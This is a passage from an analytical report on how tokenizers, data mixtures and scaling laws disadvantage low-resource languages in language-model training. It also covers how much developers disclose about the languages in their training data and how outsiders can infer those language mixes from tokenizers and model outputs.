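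Other recent measurements also show large gains for some languages and large differences between companies. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) found that the average token in Hindi text covered 1.7 bytes in GPT-2, less than one character, and 9.3 bytes in Gemma 3, about three characters. The gain for English was under 10%. *M-GATE* (2026) found that Google's tokenizer used at most 3.4 times as many tokens per character as in English, even in the languages that needed the most, while Mistral's and NVIDIA's used 10 to 13 times as many in those same languages. This comparison is rougher, because the sentences weren't translations of each other and a character carries more meaning in some scripts than in others.

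Developers usually set mixture weights in tokens, so a language that needs more tokens per sentence gets less content into training for the same weight. Suppose two languages each get 10 billion tokens. If one needs as many tokens per sentence as English and the other needs 5.9 times as many, the second language's 10 billion tokens hold as much content as 1.7 billion of the first's. Needing more tokens also reduces how much text the model can take in at once. GPT-4o's limit is 128,000 tokens, which in Amharic hold about as much content as 22,000 tokens of English.

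Processing also takes longer. When Signe and colleagues timed models on short Telugu sentences, the Qwen3 tokenizer's 6.3-fold increase in tokens made processing 6.6 to 8.2 times slower, depending on the model's size. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *The Token Tax* that doubling the tokens quadruples the cost and time of training. Applied here, that rule would have predicted a 40-fold slowdown. It holds for the part of the network that compares every token with every other, but much of the work grows only in proportion to length.

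It is less clear whether a poor tokenizer also makes a model less accurate. Lundin and colleagues tested models on questions from five subjects in 16 African languages. For the ten models whose tokens they could count, accuracy tended to be lower in languages with more tokens per word. This trend appeared in all 50 combinations of model and subject, but only 12 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A language with a poor tokenizer usually has little training text too, so this comparison can't separate the two causes. Signe and colleagues describe the wider evidence as contentious, since some studies link shorter encodings to better performance and others find no gain.

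### Fewer corrections from rarer languages

Pretraining minimises the average loss over all tokens, so a language with few tokens contributes little to it. Tokens that the model predicts badly tend to cause larger parameter updates, which can give a rare language somewhat more influence than its share of the data suggests, but this effect is usually much smaller than the difference in token counts.

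*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs in which each batch held 2,048 passages for models of 2 billion parameters or more. In a mixture of about 420 languages, chosen with the UniMax method to be fairer than the raw corpus, English had a weight of 5% and Yoruba 0.06%. An average batch therefore contained about 102 passages in English and one in Yoruba. With this imbalance, training will usually make an adjustment that helps with English even if it hurts with Yoruba.

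He, Benhaim and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* that a model's loss on a family of languages depends only on that family's share of the training mixture. Under this assumption, training on Spanish can improve a model's Portuguese because the two are in the same family, but training on English can't improve its Swahili. ATLAS tested whether training on languages outside the family also helps.

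### A law for multilingual training

Longpre and colleagues carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using a collection drawn from Common Crawl. Some models learned one language, some learned two, and others learned between 4 and about 420. The researchers tested the models in 48 languages, using a form of loss designed to allow for differences in vocabulary. They then fitted this law:

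L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

L is the loss in the target language, the language under test. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and the third shrinks as the effective data, D_eff, grows. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from the runs.

Effective data is the amount of fresh target-language text that the whole training mixture is worth:

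D_eff = S(target) + sum of τᵢ × S(transfer language i) + τ_other × S(all other languages)

The function S discounts repeated text, and each τ weights text in other languages by how much it is worth relative to text in the target language. The transfer languages are the three that most often appeared alongside the target in the training mixtures. In a hypothetical example, a model trains on 1 billion unrepeated tokens of the target language, 20 billion of a related language with a τ of 0.1, and 500 billion of everything else with a τ of 0.002. Its effective data is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 billion tokens, three quarters of which come from other languages.

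Tests on runs left out of the fitting suggest that this help is real. The researchers scored each version of the law with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. On the largest multilingual models, a version that counted only target-language text scored −0.75, while one that also counted all other text scored 0.89. On new language mixtures, those two versions scored 0.64 and 0.66, and adding separate terms for the transfer languages raised the score to 0.82. The law from He and colleagues scored 0.70 on the same mixtures. Knowing a language's share, or its family's share, is therefore useful but not enough to predict how well a model will learn it.

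### The limit on repeated text

The previous section showed how temperature sampling can make a model read a small language's text more than a hundred times. ATLAS has a formula for what those readings are worth. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on D tokens of it, counting repeats, then

S = D, if D is at most U

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], if D is greater than U

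where λ sets how fast repeated text loses its value. During the first reading, every token counts in full. After that, one more token is worth e^(−λ(D/U − 1)) of a fresh one. This value starts at 1 and falls by the same factor, e^(−λ), with each further reading. As D grows without limit, the exponential term in S goes to zero, which leaves

maximum effective data = U × (1 + 1/λ)

The first reading provides U, and all later readings together can never provide more than U/λ.

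The collection has 770 million unique Swahili tokens. Longpre and colleagues' tables of fitted constants don't include λ, so the next table uses two assumed values, 0.1 for text that loses its value slowly and 0.5 for text that loses it quickly.

| Times the model reads the Swahili text | Tokens of training | Effective data if λ = 0.1 | Effective data if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 billion | 0.77 billion | 0.77 billion |
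| 4 | 3.1 billion | 2.8 billion | 2.0 billion |
| 10 | 7.7 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.3 billion |
| 40 | 31 billion | 8.3 billion | 2.3 billion |
| No limit | No limit | 8.5 billion | 2.3 billion |

A few repeats help under either assumption, but further repeats soon add little. Swahili had a weight of 0.72% in the mixture of about 420 languages, so training on a trillion tokens would cover its text about nine times. Raising that weight tenfold would increase this to about 93 times and take 65 billion tokens of training from other languages. Swahili's effective data would rise by 65% if λ is 0.1 and by 1% if λ is 0.5.

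New text raises the ceiling itself, because the ceiling is proportional to U. Constants that Longpre and colleagues published for models trained only on Swahili give a rough idea of the effect on the loss. A model with 2 billion parameters that reads the text once would have a loss of about 1.45, of which 0.24 comes from the model's limited size and 1.21 from the limited text. If λ is 0.1, unlimited rereading would lower the text part to 0.65, and doubling the unique text as well would lower it to 0.54. Quadrupling the number of parameters would lower the size part only to 0.17. The individual numbers are not very reliable, because these constants put E at zero for Swahili, which would mean that a good enough model could predict Swahili perfectly.

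The formula may also underestimate the harm from repetition. S never falls, so the formula can't describe a model that gets worse as it memorises the same pages. It also counts every unique token equally, whether the token comes from a conversation or from another Bible commentary.

### Help from other languages

Text in other languages can take a model past the ceiling, although usually at a heavy discount. To measure how heavy, Longpre and colleagues trained some models with 2 billion parameters on a single target language and others on equal parts of the target and a second language, the source. They gave each pair a score:

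transfer score = (2d − b) / d

Here d is 42 billion tokens, and b is the total number of tokens the two-language model needs to match the one-language model's performance after d tokens. If b is 84 billion, the two-language model has trained on as much target-language text as the one-language model, so the source language neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. A score of 1 would mean that source-language text was as useful as target-language text. A score of −1 means that the model needed 50% more target-language text because it was also learning the source language.

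*Fixing the Foundation* (Kudugunta, 2026), a dissertation by one of the ATLAS researchers, includes the full matrix. Spanish and Portuguese scored 0.5 in both directions, Indonesian and Malay scored 0.4 in both directions, and Russian scored 0.3 as a source for Ukrainian. But most pairs had negative scores. The mean was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Taken at face value, these means imply that the typical two-language model needed about 12% more target-language text when the languages shared a script and 20% more when they didn't. A shared script probably helps because the two languages can use some of the same tokens.

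English was among the five best source languages for 19 of the 30 target languages in the main comparison, ahead of French with 16 and Spanish with 13. In *ATLAS*, a blog post about the research, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) attribute this to the quality, variety and quantity of web text in these languages. If they are right, English is a useful source partly because of the same skew that leaves other languages short of text.

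A place in the top five doesn't guarantee any benefit, though. In Kudugunta's matrix, every source language, including English, has a score between −1.4 and −1.2 for Yoruba. How much one language helps another is also a poor predictor of how much the second helps the first. The correlation between the two directions was −0.11 across all pairs, although related languages with the same script tended to help each other about equally.

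The evidence behind the scores is weakest for the languages with the least text. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly, all among ten languages such as English, Chinese and Hindi. They estimated the rest with a statistical model, based on how further training on one language changed the loss in others. The estimates were good when checked against measured pairs, but those pairs came from the same ten languages, so the scores for a language outside that group, such as Yoruba, are extrapolations.

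The test may also understate how much a small language gains. Training on 42 billion tokens of Swahili would mean repeating all the Swahili text in the collection about 55 times, which few developers would do. Scores were higher when models had trained on fewer tokens and when the models were larger, and 2 billion parameters is small by current standards. A language with very little text can benefit even from a source with a negative score, because the practical alternative to adding more English may be adding no text.

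### Competition for the model's capacity

Languages also compete for a fixed number of parameters. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the curse of multilinguality. To measure it, Longpre and colleagues trained models on up to 50 languages in equal shares and fitted a second law:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D_t^β

K is the number of languages, D_t is the number of training tokens in the target language, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The exponent φ is estimated at 0.11, and because it is positive, each added language makes the model's limited size matter more. The exponent ψ is estimated at −0.04, and because it is negative, each added language slightly reduces the amount of target-language text the model needs.

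If the target language keeps the same number of training tokens, D_t, going from 1 language to 50 raises the part of its loss due to model size by 54% (50^0.11 ≈ 1.54) and lowers the part due to limited text by 14% (50^(−0.04) ≈ 0.86). The curse is mild for such a large change. But if the developer keeps the total amount of training fixed, each language gets a fiftieth of the tokens, which raises the loss further. More parameters and more total training can offset the increase in loss.

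The negative ψ seems to conflict with the mostly negative transfer scores, probably because the two measure different things. A transfer score is what a pair of languages gain from each other minus what they lose by sharing parameters, while the second law estimates the gain and the loss separately. That would also explain why the scores improve in larger models, which have more capacity for both languages.

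The second law describes training in which every language has an equal share of the mixture. Most real mixtures are less even, and English may have a hundred times the weight of Yoruba. The law also does not account for repetition, although the 50 languages included some with very little text, such as Bambara and Guarani. It is better evidence that a large model can hold many languages than that it will learn the rare ones well.

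### What other languages can't teach

Loss averages over all kinds of text, and some kinds of knowledge transfer between languages more easily than others. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this transfer depends on documents that contain two languages. They trained models from scratch on English paired with French, German or Spanish, using 60 billion tokens of each language. For some models, they first removed the roughly 2% of documents that mixed the two languages.

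Without those documents, the models got much worse at translation. Their average score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Scores for answering questions across languages fell by about 10%, and those for understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. The researchers then put back only the documents that contained translations, such as theses with abstracts in two languages. These made up about 0.3% of the corpus, but restoring them raised the translation score to 20.2.

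A model can learn general connections between two languages without seeing them side by side, but it needs translated text to match individual words. The weaker models' translations often kept the general meaning but lost details. One left out "immediately" from a sentence about students receiving a grant, and another changed a man's "kids" to his "family". English, French, German and Spanish are related, share a script and have abundant text. A model would probably be worse at both general connections and word matching for a language with little text, an unrelated grammar and few translated pages.

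These experiments make the best case for transfer in fluency and reasoning, but they don't test knowledge recorded in only one language. Several of the reasoning tests are translated from English, so they cover topics found in English text. If the rules for inheriting grazing land in a district appear only on B's missing pages, the model can't learn them from English. It may learn what inheritance is from English and how to write grammatically about it from the B documents it has, and still get the rules wrong.

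Usage has the same problem. In the earlier example, a verb ending appeared in 80% of B's northern documents, none of which reached the corpus. The model might learn something about the ending from a related language with a similar one, but it couldn't learn from that language when northern speakers use theirs. The same is true of jokes, forms of address and new slang.

Gaps like these barely change the average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on knowledge found only in the missing text, and the model's loss on those tokens is higher by 5, a very large increase. The average then rises by 0.005. Better transfer from English could easily lower the loss on the other 999 tokens by more than that, so the model's average loss in B would improve even though it had still learned nothing about the grazing land.

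## What do developers disclose about the languages in their data?

The formulas in the previous section require figures that usually only the developer has, such as how much unique text the corpus contains in a language and how heavily training sampled it. Google published both for mT5 in 2020, and the corpus is public. The paper by Xue and colleagues has a table of the tokens, pages and share of training for every language, which is the source of the earlier figures for Javanese.

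Other early disclosures were less useful for identifying languages. According to Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, Google DeepMind named the 20 largest web domains in MassiveWeb, a dataset behind its 2021 model Gopher. Those domains supplied 15% of the dataset. Such a list gives a fair idea of the kinds of text in a corpus, but only limited evidence of its languages.

Companies now publish a model card or system card with each major release, and the passages on training data mostly list types of source. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, describes "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who agreed to its use, and data that Anthropic generated. The equivalent section of *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's card for a newer model, opens in almost the same words. Open Future's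 *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Google's for Gemini 3 describe their data only very briefly, much like the cards for earlier versions.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic check on these companies is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It lists 100 pieces of information and gives a company one point for each one it has published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The mean score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

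Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers made many indicators stricter, and of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and these four got between 14 and 32 points. Without them, the 2025 mean would have been 49. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

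Five of the indicators cover the training data: its size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether it is described in enough detail to replicate. Companies averaged 15% on these five, their lowest average in any area. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although Google had published the mT5 table five years earlier. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size of their data.

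Only IBM and Writer, which both sell AI mainly to businesses, met the language indicator. IBM was the only one to meet the indicators for access and replication. AI21 Labs scored 92% on how it acquires data and zero on the data's properties, so a company can explain in detail where its text comes from without giving a figure for any language.

The models in that edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, have since been replaced. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet.

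### What IBM and Writer published

The two companies, IBM and Writer, gave the language shares of their data in reports to the index, Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* and *Writer Transparency Report*. IBM's figures leave out computer code.

| Language | IBM (Granite 3.3) | Writer (Palmyra X5) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 82% |
| French | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Spanish | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| German | 2.0% | 2.1% |
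| Japanese | 1.5% | no figure |
| Chinese | 1.5% | no figure |
| Portuguese | 1.3% | no figure |
| Italian | 0.78% | no figure |
| Dutch | 0.59% | no figure |
| Czech | 0.28% | no figure |
| Korean | 0.20% | no figure |
| Arabic | 0.19% | 1.7% |
| Unknown or other | 6.9% | 5.0% |

The table includes no low-resource languages, and the index doesn't require any. A developer earns the point for language composition by reporting every language that makes up at least 1% of its data. Gujarati makes up 0.0127% of pages in Common Crawl, about one-eightieth of that threshold. A developer can therefore earn the point without disclosing anything about most of the world's languages.

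Even for Arabic, IBM's figure is hard to interpret. The "unknown" group is 36 times as large as the Arabic one, so if 3% of the unknown documents were in Arabic, the Arabic share would double. IBM also counted documents before it sampled them for training, and it had 421 English documents for every Arabic one. If it kept that proportion in training, and the documents were of similar length, the model got 421 times as much English as Arabic. If it used mT5's sampling exponent of 0.3, the ratio was about 6 to 1. It isn't clear from IBM's report which ratio is closer.

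IBM's description of its filters is more informative about the missing languages. One step keeps only text that a program identifies as one of the twelve languages in the table. A page in Hindi, Swahili or Bengali could pass that step only if the program mislabelled it. Its inclusion probability was therefore close to zero, which no reweighting of IBM's corpus could correct. An outsider can work this out from one sentence about the filter, without seeing the data.

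Outsiders' ability to access or replicate IBM's training data is also fairly limited. The only other organisations with direct access are Red Hat, which IBM owns, and Schellman, a firm that audited IBM for a certificate in AI management. Neither was given access to look for language bias. IBM lists its datasets, links to the public ones and has released the recipe it used to filter Common Crawl. Someone with enough computing power could use these to rebuild much of the corpus, but not the datasets that IBM licensed or keeps to itself.

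### What the law requires

California and the European Union now both require developers to publish something about their training data, but neither requires language shares.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems available to people in the state. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses at least twelve topics, according to a court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes these topics, which include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted, private or synthetic material. A breakdown by language isn't among them. OpenAI's filing under the law lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, which is about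 as much detail as a system card would give.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content on an official template (Article 53(1)(d)). This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, and enforcement started a year later. Providers of some older models have until 2027 to comply.

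The template has a field for the "linguistic characteristics of the overall training data". Providers only have to give a description, so a sentence without numbers is enough. For the amount of text, they tick one of three ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Even if a provider in that range reported that 0.01% of its text was in Amharic, readers couldn't tell whether that meant just over one billion tokens or ten billion.

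The form has much more room for the sources of the data than for its languages, which fits the purpose of the law. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. An overall percentage for Amharic wouldn't help a publisher find out whether a developer copied its website.

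### What the European summaries contain

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the languages in its flagship model's data in one sentence. According to OpenAI, English is strongly covered, the EU's official languages have "substantial representation", and the data also includes languages from other parts of the world. English is the only language it names. The EU's official languages range from German to Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, so "substantial" must cover very different amounts of text.

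The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), which covers a model that came out nine months earlier. Between the two summaries, the period of web crawling changed from "2018 – August 2025" to "March 2013 – May 2026", and the amount of video moved up to the highest range. The language mix may also have changed, but a reader couldn't tell from the summaries.

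In both summaries, OpenAI also says that it uses AI models to generate extra training data for areas where specialised data is scarce, including languages. Some of what its models learn about small languages may therefore come from text that another model wrote. OpenAI doesn't name the languages or say how much data it generates for them.

Anthropic (2026) is a little more specific in its summary for Claude Opus 5. It names English, Chinese, French and Spanish as examples of languages with many speakers, and Basque, Breton and Korean as examples with "comparably lower volumes". This establishes that the corpus contains some Basque and Breton. But Korean has around 80 million speakers and Breton a few hundred thousand at most, so grouping them together gives little indication of how much text the corpus contains in either language.

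The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, searches for these summaries and grades them. Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five by 12 January 2026. By early December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, along with 46 models for which a summary seemed to be required but the lab hadn't found one. Those 46 include several Granite models and Palmyra X5 and X6, which come from the two companies that gave the Transparency Index their language shares.

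The lab gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. In August it had found similar problems across most providers (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Many providers named Common Crawl as a source but did not say which of its crawls they had used. Common Crawl publishes language statistics for its crawls, so naming the crawls would let outsiders look up the language mix the developer started from. None of the providers had named the individual websites they crawled themselves, although the template asks for domains.

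### The xAI case

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's law took effect. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. Its main arguments are that the law takes its trade secrets, which it regards as property, and forces it to speak.

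xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its brief (quoted in Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). Bonta replied in July that the law is an ordinary regulation of commercial speech because it requires factual information to help consumers choose between products (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The appeal was still pending when Orr wrote about it in late October, and the law remains in force.

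Neither outcome would directly produce any language figures, since the law doesn't require them, but the case could affect whether a state can require them later. If requiring even a high-level summary were found unconstitutional, a requirement to publish a full language table would be unlikely to survive. Meanwhile, xAI has published European summaries for at least two of its Grok models.

### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

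Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to say little about their sources. Anthropic settled one such case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion, and Wan and colleagues think that the continuing litigation discourages companies from describing their data. The lawsuits are a much weaker reason to withhold language shares, because a novelist who learns that 0.2% of a corpus is in Korean still can't tell whether it contains a particular book.

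Trade secrecy is a better argument for withholding information, at least about mixture weights. To find good weights, a developer has to train many models on different mixtures and compare them, and a competitor could copy a published set without doing that work. But IBM's figures describe the documents it had before sampling, so they disclose the composition of the corpus without the weights used in training. A bare list of the languages that a filter lets through would reveal even less, and it would be very useful to speakers of the languages left out.

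The European Commission tried to balance these interests in its template. According to its *General FAQ*, the level of detail required varies by type of source in order to protect trade secrets. Open Future (2024), a think tank that campaigned for a more demanding template, argued that trade secrets shouldn't be a blanket excuse where people have legitimate reasons to want the information. It regards data transparency as necessary for any audit of a model. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports California in the xAI case for a broader reason. In *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, it argues that the companies shouldn't decide what the public gets to know about their systems.

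The behaviour of IBM and Writer suggests that secrecy is partly a choice. The index's four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the others for openness about data, computing and other resources. Heiko Ludwig, who manages data platforms for IBM's models, describes openness as part of the sales pitch, saying "Here is how the sausage is made" (IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*). But IBM and Writer may also have less to lose, because their models aren't the ones competitors most want to copy. Their customers may also have more influence, since a bank buying AI software can insist on answers and a ChatGPT user can't. Their example shows that publishing language shares is feasible, though OpenAI and Google might lose more by doing it.

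### Contents, reasons and the text itself

Orr doubts that more detailed lists of contents would make companies accountable, because knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why that material was included. Outsiders don't know, for example, how the companies' own crawlers find new pages or which ones they visit first. Orr also argues that dataset documentation tends to present a messy series of decisions as a tidy plan, which hides the points at which someone could have objected.

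Comparing a corpus's contents with a target, such as each language's share of speakers, can be enough to detect selection bias. An accurate statement that 0.005% of the documents were in Amharic would show a large gap, whatever the reason for it. Correcting the gap by weighting also requires the inclusion probabilities, which a list of contents doesn't give. IBM's filter rule is valuable because it reveals some of them. Developers could publish such rules without listing any websites.

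A published figure can also be wrong, and outsiders can't find out without access to the text. The Marathi entry in the mT5 table looks like any other. Chung and colleagues could discover how much of that text wasn't proper Marathi only because the corpus was public. The share IBM reports for Arabic may be more accurate, but nobody outside the company can check it against the files.

Researchers can also measure the effect of an individual decision if they have the corpus from before and after that step. They did this for C4's banned-word filter, which removed text in African American Language. Language percentages in a transparency report would not have revealed that loss, because the dialect would have counted as English.

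The best grades on the AI Accountability Lab's tracker mostly go to open projects, including models from the French company Pleias and Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative. Both have an A or better for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Developers can therefore give detailed answers within the template, although even a fully open project can't document what Common Crawl missed.

For most widely used models, outsiders can see neither the training text nor the share of it in each language. Anyone who wants to know how much Amharic went into GPT-6 Astra, for example, has to estimate it from the trained model.

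## How much of the language mix can be inferred from a finished model?

An outsider can try to estimate how much Amharic a model was trained on by examining its tokenizer, sampling the text it writes, or testing whether particular documents were in its training data. Tokenizers give the most precise figures, but those figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which can differ a lot from the pretraining corpus.

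### Working backwards from a tokenizer

At each step, byte-pair encoding joins the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in its sample of text. The finished tokenizer includes the full list of these joins, called merges, because it has to repeat them in the same order to split new text. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this list to work out what the sample contained in *Data Mixture Inference*. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, joins a semicolon to a line break. That must have been the most frequent pair left after the first 51 merges, so the sample must have contained a lot of computer code.

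The auditor needs the tokenizer's list of merges and some text in each language, but doesn't need access to the model. Many companies with closed models publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate what a query will cost.

Suppose a developer built a tokenizer from text in languages A and B, and an auditor counts how often four letter pairs occur in a sample of each language.

| Pair | Occurrences per 1,000 pairs in A | Occurrences per 1,000 pairs in B |
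|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 0 |
| ka | 2 | 50 |
| lo | 9 | 28 |
| in | 20 | 5 |

The tokenizer's list has these merges in the order th, ka, lo, in. If b is B's share of the developer's text, then th occurred 30(1 − b) times per 1,000 pairs, and ka occurred 2(1 − b) + 50b times. Since th came first,

30(1 − b) ≥ 2(1 − b) + 50b

and b is at most 35.9%. The same reasoning for ka and in, which B and A respectively use more, gives a b of at least 28.6%. The fact that lo came before in raises this minimum to 32.4%. Four merges have therefore narrowed B's share to between 32.4% and 35.9%. These four pairs have no letters in common, so merging one doesn't change the counts of the others. In general the auditor has to apply each merge to the sample text and count again before considering the next.

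A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each merged pair had to be more common than every other pair at its step. This can produce tens of billions of inequalities. The auditor finds the shares by linear programming, a standard method for choosing the best values under constraints of this kind. Because the auditor's samples never match the developer's text exactly, some of the inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow any of them to be violated and choose the shares that make the total violation as small as possible. They used up to the first 30,000 merges, and solving for a commercial tokenizer could take a day.

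### How accurate the method is

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on 100 tokenizers built from known random mixtures of 112 languages. The base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error averaged −7.69, against −3.82 for random guessing. These values correspond to typical errors of about 0.014 and 1.2 percentage points per language, when the average language had a share of 0.9%. They also tried estimating the shares from how compactly the tokenizer encoded each language, compared with a tokenizer built for that language alone. This scored −4.15, a typical error of about 0.8 points, so counting tokens per sentence is a poor way to estimate a language's share.

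This test was very favourable to the auditor, whose text came from the same collection as the developer's. That collection had only one megabyte of Swahili, so the two Swahili samples must have been largely the same text. In a harder test with ten languages, the researchers built the tokenizers from web pages but gave the auditor text from Wikipedia, and the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7 points. That is much better than guessing, which was off by about 12 points, but larger than the entire share of most languages in a real corpus. Even an error of 0.014 points is three times Amharic's share of pages in Common Crawl.

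The method was also less accurate for tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes, with a typical error of about 0.9 points in mixtures of ten languages. Text in languages with many characters is spread over more pairs, so its merges come later in the list and the method underestimates those languages' share. Gemma and the first Llama and Mistral models use character-based tokenizers.

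### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

Hayase and colleagues applied the method to ten tokenizers that companies and open projects had released by mid-2024. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Tokenizer | Text in languages other than English | Computer code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 3.2% | 62.6% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 3.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma | 28.4% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 32.8% |
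| Mistral NeMo | 46.6% | 18.3% |

Some of the results agree with what was already known. The method estimated that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on text that was 99% English, which is consistent with OpenAI having filtered that model's data to be English only. The estimates for GPT-4o also fit the token counts from Churchill and Skiena. Hindi needs far fewer tokens in GPT-4o than in GPT-4, and its estimated share of the tokenizer's sample rose from 0.0% to 1.4%. Amharic still needs many more tokens than English, and its estimated share stayed at 0.0%.

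The smallest estimates look much less reliable. The method gave Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers, 0.2% of GPT-4o's sample, the same as Slovak. It also gave Tatar a larger share than Hungarian, although the researchers' web collection had about 180 times as much Hungarian as Tatar. The method has to assign all the developer's text to the categories the auditor supplies, so the estimate for a small language may include text that fits none of them well.

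No one seems to have published similar estimates for the tokenizers of newer models. They would be impossible for models whose tokenizers are kept private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3. A developer who publishes a tokenizer can't easily hide evidence of the language mix by shuffling the merges, since that would change how the tokenizer splits words and could make some tokens unreachable.

### The tokenizer's mix and the model's mix

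The biggest weakness of the method is that developers can build the tokenizer from one mixture and train the model on another. For Llama 3, Meta took the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. Hayase and colleagues analysed only the added merges, and estimated that 48.5% of the text behind them was in languages other than English. Meta had said only that more than 5% of the model's pretraining data was non-English. If the true figure was 8%, treating the tokenizer's mix as the model's would overestimate the non-English share sixfold.

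The estimate may still be accurate for the tokenizer's training data. GPT-3.5's merges already covered English well, so it would make sense for Meta to add merges for languages that the old tokenizer handled badly. A company building a tokenizer from scratch might also give extra weight to small languages, because adding text in them takes few resources at that stage. GPT-4o's estimated 39% could therefore be well above the non-English share of its pretraining data.

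A tokenizer can also mislead an auditor if it was reused from an earlier model. OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, and several open models, including OLMo, use the tokenizer from an earlier model, GPT-NeoX. An auditor who analysed OLMo's tokenizer would learn about GPT-NeoX's data rather than OLMo's.

### Counting what the model writes

A model trained on more French than Amharic should generate more French when it isn't told what to write. *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this tendency to estimate the training mixture. The auditor gives a base model only the marker for the start of a document, has it generate many texts, and sorts them with a classifier. The method requires a base model because a chatbot normally responds in the language of the message it receives.

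The last step, which converts shares of the output into shares of the training data, rests on two assumptions. One is that a category's share of the output equals e^(−average loss), where the average is over texts in that category. The other is a formula for how the loss depends on the mixture:

loss on category i = cᵢ + kᵢ × e^(sum of tᵢⱼ × αⱼ)

Here αⱼ is the share of category j in the training data, and the other letters are constants. If both assumptions hold, the auditor can solve for the shares.

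The first assumption does not hold in general. The derivation replaces the average of e^(−loss) with e^(−average loss), but for two texts with losses of 1 and 5, the former is 0.19 and the latter is 0.05. The second assumption may be reasonable, but an outsider doesn't know the constants, and estimating them usually requires training many models on different mixtures.

In their only test, Liang and colleagues left out the conversion and used each category's share of the model's output directly as the estimate of its share of the training data. They generated 100,000 texts with MAP-NEO 7B, an open model with documented training data, and sorted them by type, such as web pages and code. The estimates were about right for web pages and code, which made up much of the data, and wrong for the other categories. The researchers attributed the errors to messy output and their classifier, which was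 just over 90% accurate.

### Correcting the classifier's mistakes

A newer method, which Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLMSurgeon*, corrects for the classifier's errors. The auditor first runs the classifier on documents of known type to measure how often it mistakes each type for every other. Suppose it labels 2% of A documents as B and correctly labels 90% of B documents. If it then labels 6% of a model's output as B, the true share b satisfies

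0.02 × (1 − b) + 0.90 × b = 0.06

so b is 4.5%. With more categories, a computer solves a set of such equations, keeping every share at zero or above and making them add up to 100%.

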